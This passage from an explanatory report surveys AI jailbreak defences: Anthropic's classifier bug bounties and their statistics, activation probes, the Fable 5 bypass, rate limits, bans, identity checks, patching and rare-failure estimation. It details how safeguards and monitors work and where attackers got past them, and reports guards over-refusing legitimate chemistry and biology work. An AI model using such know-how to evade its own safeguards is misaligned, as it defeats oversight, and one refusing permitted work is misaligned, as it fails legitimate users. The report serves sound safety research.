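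The 183 participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours each, a serious effort for a volunteer but not for a state or a criminal organisation. The bounty also required only half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

The result's main weakness is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so such a high refusal rate makes the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks less impressive.

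### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge to break its constitutional classifiers. Each of the eight levels had a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account (2025), 13,960 people took part, but its main figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one level. Those 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours.

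Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The other two had answered every question, but not with one general strategy. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

People who failed to find a universal jailbreak of this guard spent most of the 3,700 hours, while the winning team needed at most a week. The total therefore doesn't measure how much work such a jailbreak takes. That depends on the most capable people willing to try, and an average over everyone who tried is a poor guide to what they can do.

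Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them, and retrain the classifiers once it understood the problem. Both points are fair, and the first is consistent with the results from SlowFuzz, which found much worse inputs when it had precise feedback.

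### What the guard cost

Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. On a large set of synthetic attacks, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

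That study did not show that any single version could both withstand human attackers and refuse little traffic. People attacked a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The 0.38-point increase in refusals also covers only one subject. When the researchers used the improved method with the broader list for all four kinds of weapon, false positives were about 1.74% of traffic.

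Reducing misses tends to increase refusals, so a low miss rate means little without the refusal rate. The researchers also found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so chemists and their students were affected more than the overall figure suggests. If a guard blocks too much of their legitimate work, they have a reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the company Scale AI, accordingly count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure of the model.

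### Judging the whole exchange

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports results for what it calls the last-generation system, which again had separate input and output classifiers. Participants made about 695,000 attempts against it and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning strategies that worked on more than five of eight target questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight, and the participants who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average.

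That is about as long as the average participant had spent on the 2025 prototype without success. Judging by these figures, the last-generation system was weaker than the prototype, but it was far more usable because it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

Part of the problem was that each classifier received only half of the conversation, and either half can look harmless without the other. The redesign began by replacing both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context.

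Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. One of the two worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. However, running a larger model than the old output classifier over every reply increased the guard's computation by half.

### A cheap first stage

The second step reduced the computation needed by putting a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes on about 10% of them, and only the stronger one can trigger a refusal. Because a false alarm at the first stage usually leads only to a second check, Anthropic could set that stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in its own collection.

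The first classifier uses about a third as much compute per run as the second. If one run of the second classifier is one unit, the first stage uses about 33 units for every 100 exchanges and the second about 10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. The two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software together cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. The newer second-stage classifier alone produced a threefold reduction, so the two-stage design explains only part of the saving.

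Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and no single jailbreak answered all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote in the study, experts working outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the bounty did not reveal.

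### Probes on the model's own activity

With most of the cost now in the first stage, the third step was to replace that stage with something almost free. Anthropic used a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier that can read a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the study's example model, which has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

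Training the probe was harder than running it because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful.

The researchers solved this by weighting each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before σ converts it. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless reply is penalised heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not set off the alarm.

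In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an external classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two external classifiers helped less because they agreed with each other more closely.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's words more easily than its internal activity. The comparison of probes with other classifiers is weak support for this, because it used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests in which the attackers were trying to beat other guards. The later test of the complete system is better evidence, since participants were attacking a guard that contained a probe.

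### What the comparison can support

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

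Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% rate of the previous-generation system in the table. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the guard ran alongside real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger sample than the 5,000 conversations behind the 0.38%.

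The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the last generation, which had 18.7 vulnerabilities per million attempts, the participants' 198,000 attempts should have found about 3.7, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation understates the role of chance because it treats attempts as independent, when one person may spend hundreds of attempts refining a single idea. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment rules between some of the tests.

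A bug bounty tests only the strategies its participants try, however many attempts they make, whereas the theorem behind universal hashing covers every set of keys an attacker could choose in advance. The bounty measures how much effort those participants needed against one version of the guard, but it gives no upper limit on what a different attacker could achieve. Anthropic also has to repeat the work whenever it changes the guard or the model.

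### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic extended the approach to cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older and less capable model answers instead. This is a milder way of failing closed, since the user still gets a reply, but one that can do less damage. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, the company expected this fallback to occur in under 5% of sessions.

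SC Media reported the test results from the model's system card, the developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. Other outside testers found a handful more. Expert Insights adds that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

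Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

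Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. Yet a government's reaction to this single missed request, rather than any load on the servers, caused a denial of service that lasted nearly three weeks for legitimate users.

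Anthropic retrained its classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This repair is more like blocking one published set of colliding keys than changing the hash function, because it doesn't guarantee protection against the next technique. Anthropic writes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

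Anthropic relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that poses little danger. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, the company added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional biologists still can't use the model for much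 of their work. Many of the earlier refusals were therefore avoidable, but avoiding them took specialists weeks of work.

### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Shortly after Fable 5's release, an AI researcher announced that he had jailbroken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only got past the model's conversational refusals, not the separate classifiers that protect against the most serious dangers. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the defender decides which successes count, and that decision affects every total in the published tests.

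Anthropic has drafted a public scale for rating jailbreaks with other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly to settle such disputes. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, even if it works for many tasks.

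Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest level on the severity scale, so this does not rule out that someone has found a jailbreak at level 3 or below. The card also describes a wider safety margin because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

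### Measurements at other companies

OpenAI also combines several layers of safeguards, including, since GPT-5.6, classifiers that work on a model's activations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training methods. It also reports in its safety overview that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't seem to come simply from a stricter threshold.

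In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

GPT-5.6 Sol thus withstood FAR.AI's attacks although it had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own test. The tests used different attacks and may have covered different layers of protection, so neither result can be inferred from the other. In a third test, from Scale AI, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. Every closed model from a leading company broke the rules in fewer than 16% of cases, and the best two in fewer than 1%, while the leading model with downloadable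 weights did so in 44%.

### How long experts need

The time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours in the tests behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. UKTN (2025) put the increase at about 40-fold, and Computer Weekly noted that it took place over several generations of models. A 40-fold increase from ten minutes, for example, would be just under seven hours, or about one working day. According to the UK government, every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

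AISI's figure of several hours is far below the 1,736 hours that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's redesigned guard without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's figures cover various systems, so the results don't contradict each other. But AISI's specialists attack safeguards professionally, and the number of hours a guard has survived means little without knowing who was attacking it. Automation also changes how long an attack takes. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its redesign, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

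### The case for making attacks expensive

Anthropic responds to such evidence by arguing that a guard can reduce harm without being unbreakable. A calculation by Sharma and colleagues gives this argument some support for weapons that take many steps to make. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate achieved by their most successful participant, the chance of getting detailed answers at all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty.

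The researchers call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the safeguard's strength. It assumes that the steps are independent, but a strategy that works on one question may well work on similar ones. An attacker can also retry a question or find the missing answer in a textbook. Still, the model helps explain why a jailbreak that works on six questions out of ten is much less useful than one that works on all ten, and why Anthropic pays more for a jailbreak that works on all of them.

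Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. When Anthropic applied two of the attacks from its tests to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An amateur who depends on the model would have trouble noticing the extra mistakes. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

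The argument that attackers need many answers is weaker in cybersecurity, where one can be enough. An attacker who learned of a single unknown flaw in widely used software could do great harm, even if the jailbreak that revealed it never worked again. Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise the level of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if one of its results is dangerous enough.

As with the colliding strings for Perl, the first attacker also puts in most of the effort. A jailbreak that took 30 hours to find may take minutes to repeat once somebody publishes it, and it remains easy to repeat until Anthropic notices and retrains its classifiers.

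## Rate limits, bans and the number of attempts an attacker gets

A guard that fails on one attempt in 100,000 may be very safe or almost useless, depending on how many attempts an attacker can make. AI providers try to reduce that number with usage limits, bans and identity checks, and they patch their guards so that earlier attempts are no longer useful to the attacker. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how much each measure achieves.

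### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt gets past a guard with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the formula gives these results.

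| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

At the top of the table, halving the number of attempts roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. At the bottom, halving it barely changes that chance, because an attacker with 500,000 attempts still succeeds 99.3% of the time. A limit on attempts therefore protects a guard only if it keeps N well below 1/p. An account limited to 100 attempts a day would need almost three years to make 100,000, but 1,000 such accounts could make them in a day.

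The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request. Suppose a guard always blocks half of an attacker's questions and lets the other half through on 2% of attempts. The average p is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts per question will succeed on practically every question, when they would actually succeed on 50% of them.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this variation with a beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of questions that still have no harmful answer after N attempts falls in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many questions very rarely get one. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by about 60%. Using 100 attempts per question, they predicted success rates at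 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (though their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a test that allows only one attempt can rank attacks wrongly.

### Learning from refusals and losing accounts

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a person who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four successful entrants in the company's public challenge each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Getting an acceptable answer to the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. Even after seven successes, the last question took at least three more hours.

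A small amount of learning can outweigh a strict limit on attempts. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, starts at one in 100,000, and the attacker learns enough from every 1,000 refusals to double it. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, compared with 9.5% without learning. An attacker who didn't learn would need about a million attempts to have the same chance.

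Attempts can also be dependent in ways that help the defender. A classifier guard gives the same text practically the same score each time, so sending one text 1,000 times is little better than sending it once. Providers can also ban accounts. If a provider detects 1% of attempts and bans the account immediately, each account lasts about 100 attempts, and the attacker's chance of succeeding with it before the ban is about p/(p + 0.01), or one in 1,000. The attacker still needs about 100,000 attempts on average, but must spread them over about 1,000 accounts. How well the ban works depends on how much it costs to open a new account.

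### Forecasting from small tests

Developers have to estimate p before release, when they can test only a tiny fraction of the requests a model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can produce many different answers. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the harmful behaviour. A query that produces no harmful answer in 100 attempts may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, so this probability is more informative than a single pass or fail.

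They then rank the queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top one roughly marks the riskiest 0.1% and the tenth marks the riskiest 1%. Among 100,000 queries in real use, the worst should lie near the riskiest 0.001%, which the test is too small to reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests how to extrapolate that far. If the elicitation probability at each cut-off is written as 10^(−x), x shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

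For example, suppose the probability is one in a million at the riskiest 1% and one in 10,000 at the riskiest 0.1%. The value of x has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third give 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about one in 460 at the riskiest 0.01% and one in 60 at the riskiest 0.001%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They can then forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful behaviour, which is

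1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each query.

Most of the tests used automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the models and sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. When they forecast the highest probability that a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler statistical model.

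A tenfold error is small for an extrapolation of this size but matters a lot when setting a limit. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 63%, not 9.5%. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. But a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term also gave accurate forecasts.

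The more serious limitation is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, or users whose requests change over time. Their method forecasts what happens when many people send more of the same kinds of request. It is little help in predicting whether someone searching for a failure will find one, just as the odds of a collision among random keys are little help when an attacker chooses the keys.

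### Measuring very rare failures

A series of tests without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate were 3/N, all N tests would pass about 5% of the time, so N passes in a row rule out rates above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.15%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

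Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a more efficient method for developers who have a model from both before and after safety training. Developers measure how the training changed the probability of each word, then push the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures become common enough to count. From those failures they calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the researchers estimated rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

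Other researchers use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that fails often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by shifting the original's activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead, and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events. For events rarer than one in ten million, though, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The researchers used only small models because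 checking the estimates took so much sampling.

Rare failures can also be approached in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a failure's probability into a product of larger probabilities, so nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give a probability of one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and directs more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

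Such rates matter at the scale of commercial models because a failure with a probability of one in a billion has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a billion requests. But most of these methods measure random variation in a model's answers to a given prompt, whereas an attacker chooses the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) did search for inputs that lead to rare outputs in small models, and concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would require new methods.

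### What limits control

Operators can limit the number of live attempts, the size of each request and the total load. Size limits are especially effective when work grows faster than the input. Tomcat's handling of form parameters took quadratic work, so a 20-fold cut in input size reduced the work per request 400-fold. The operator also needs a rate limit to keep the attacker from making up the difference with more requests. Most ReDoS studies assumed that servers had neither size limits nor rate limits.

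If the work is only proportional to the input size n, a size limit doesn't reduce the total work an attacker can cause, because the attacker can split the same data into smaller requests. A size limit also does little to prevent wrong verdicts, since a short request can be as harmful as a long one.

Usage limits make attempts scarcer or more expensive even when they are meant to ration computing capacity. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic let some subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then charged for it through credits. An attacker pays for refused attempts as well as successful ones if the provider charges for both.

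These limits don't apply to work the attacker does elsewhere. Crosby and Wallach found their colliding strings for Perl before sending anything to a target, and anyone can query OpenAI's downloadable guards on their own computer as often as they like. Attacks that beat a copy may fail against the real guard, but if 1% of them work, the attacker needs about 100 live attempts on average instead of 100,000. If somebody else has already published an attack that works, one live attempt may be enough.

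### False alarms and automatic bans

A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests raises 1,000 false flags per million. If 100 attacks arrive with that million and the guard catches all of them, only about 9% of its flags are for actual attacks.

The repeated-attempts formula applies to honest users too. If 0.1% of harmless requests are wrongly flagged, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag, so a provider can't reasonably ban people after the first. Banning them after the third flag would still ban about 8% of such users, and banning them after the fifth would ban about 0.4%.

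False flags fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects, not on users at random as assumed in the figures above. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, one version of Anthropic's classifiers had a false-positive rate of 17.9%. At that rate, a biologist would get five flags in about 28 requests.

Human review can catch such mistakes, but there are too many flags to review them all. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a service that received a billion harmless requests a day would wrongly flag a million of them. Reviewing those flags at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company reserves in-depth investigation for "a limited subset of cases" with signs of serious real-world harm.

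OpenAI also escalates its penalties. Its *Safety checks* describes the process for businesses that build products on GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If these requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. If OpenAI suspects an individual, it may hold back the answer until further checks finish, so an innocent person only has to wait.

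Businesses can also give each user a stable identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI blocks an identifier only when it is highly confident of a violation, which is sensible because it cannot unblock one. The block works only if the business stops that person from opening another account.

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* gives only 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year.

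The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to 11% between the 2024 and 2026 figures. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or heard from different kinds of users. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, but the true error rate is probably much higher, because more than 96% of the banned accounts have no appeal on record and some of their owners may have had good grounds to appeal. The totals are also a poor measure of jailbreaking, since Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons, such as registration from a country it doesn't serve.

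### Replacement accounts and identity checks

Attackers can replace banned accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

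The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which might never trigger a per-account limit. The developers wanted useful answers, not forbidden ones, so they weren't trying to get past a guard. But if a guard failed once in every 100,000 independent attempts, 16 million attempts would succeed about 160 times.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent traffic in synchronised patterns, and very similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times. A query budget therefore has to cover a group of related accounts, not each account separately. This detection works best against attackers who need a lot of traffic, and would be less useful against someone who needs only a few live attempts.

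Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic has introduced them for some uses of Claude. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that users may have to take a live selfie. Verification can fail for innocent reasons, such as a blurry photo or an expired document, so users get several tries, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

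Providers also use identity checks to relax their safeguards for professionals. In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot for people who defend computer systems, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Applicants show government identification, and OpenAI considers other signals such as the condition of their device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members must also have a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one return to standard access.

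Anthropic likewise exempts some organisations from its real-time classifiers after manually reviewing their legitimacy and security practices. Such exemptions let a provider keep a strict threshold for the public without blocking all legitimate specialists. They also make the exempt accounts worth stealing, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials.

### Rapid patching

A patch can make an attacker's earlier work useless. Anthropic tested how quickly it could retrain its classifiers, using about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by outside testers. The company split the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the older half, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 190 on average to succeed once, instead of nine.

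This probably overstates the benefit against attackers who can adapt. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old guard and had no chance to study the new one. Their prompts may also have resembled the earlier ones because they came from the same programme. The result is good evidence that a patch can work against close variants of a known attack, but weaker evidence about what happens once attackers respond to the patch.

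Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to make many adjustments within one to ten days, but flaws that require a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix. The patch also raised the false-positive rate on the set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, much as the patch for Fable 5 caused more false alarms in routine coding.

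The provider also has to learn about an attack before fixing it. Anthropic pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, has outside firms watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations. In 2025 its top reward was $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. An attacker who could sell a jailbreak for more, or who wants to use it privately, has little reason to report it.

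Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If that is right, someone who needs weeks of guidance to build a weapon would keep losing access, but a cyberattacker who needs only one answer could get it while a jailbreak still works. Some jailbreaks may take a long time to patch because they exploit a basic ability of the model, which Anthropic treats as a reason to rate them as more severe.

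## Which defences lasted and what corresponds to them in AI safeguards

Patches and bans make a known attack less useful but don't fix the guard's other mistakes. Some software repairs achieved more because they made the slow case impossible or nearly harmless. The table compares six kinds of defence and gives the nearest AI counterpart of each.

| Defence | How it fared | How it failed | Nearest AI counterpart |
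|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the worst case (balanced trees, memoisation, linear-time matching) | Best record; works even if the attacker has read the code | Some regex features and DNSSEC checks have no fast method; adoption is partial | Guards with a fixed running time; nothing equivalent for verdicts |
| Secret randomness (keyed hashes) | Strong when the function is sound and the seed stays secret | Weak functions, short or leaked seeds, later changes that removed the seed | Random changes to a text before checking it; unpublished guards |
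| Work caps | Quick to add; limit damage from flaws nobody has found yet | Counted the wrong work, missed some routes, let unfinished checks pass | Token budgets for reasoning guards |
| Scheduling by cost | Kept nearly all honest traffic flowing in tests | Needs an estimate of the work in advance | Checking the cheapest requests first |
| Blocking known bad inputs | Stops repeats of one attack | Attackers produce new inputs cheaply | Retraining a classifier on reported jailbreaks |
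| Limiting attempts | Makes attacks slower and more expensive | Replacement identities; little help if one input is enough | Usage limits, bans, identity checks |

Blocking known inputs is the weakest of these defences. Crosby and Wallach could easily generate tens of thousands of colliding keys, so no list of forbidden keys could have been complete. Blocking known jailbreaks works somewhat better, because a classifier trained on one jailbreak also catches close variants.

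Limits on attempts also weaken when attackers adapt to them. Da Dalt and Perrig (2026) simulated a system that finds and slows the heaviest senders on a network, then trained an attacker to send as much as possible without triggering it. The attacker exceeded the bandwidth cap by up to 299%.

Removing the worst case works best when it changes how fast the work grows with input size. Making the same algorithm faster may only postpone the problem. In *SurgeProtector*, Atre, Sadok and colleagues (2022) discuss a 2018 flaw in how Linux reassembles network traffic. A patch sped up the processing enough that the attack was no longer critical, but they expect the attack to become a problem again as networks get faster. Even new algorithms may not remove the problem entirely, as Bhuiyan and colleagues found for several regex engines.

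### What a proof can cover

A limit on running time is easy to state exactly. A programmer can prove that a balanced tree stays within such a limit for every possible set of keys, and a company can prove that a classifier guard with a cap on input length does too.

Proving that the guard's verdicts are correct would require an equally exact definition of a harmful text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that harmful behaviour has "no natural specification" in terms of text, and that nobody had formally verified whether a guard enforces its written rules. They therefore framed the problem in terms of the numbers inside the classifier instead of the text.

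They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers and recorded the numbers that reached the last layer. They then drew a box around these numbers, giving each a lowest and a highest value. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score. The lowest score in the box therefore comes from setting each number to whichever end of its range gives the lower sum.

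Suppose there are only two numbers. One has a weight of 2 and ranges from 1 to 3, and the other has a weight of −1 and ranges from 0 to 4. The lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which converts to a score of about 0.12. If even this score were above the blocking threshold, the classifier would provably flag everything in the box.

All three classifiers failed the test, including one that had labelled 98.5% of 200 test texts correctly. These failures don't mean that the proof found many new attacks, because a box can contain combinations of numbers that no real text produces, and Kezins and colleagues had no way to turn a point in the box back into text. But some of the toxic texts they used to draw the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, so at least some of the gaps were real.

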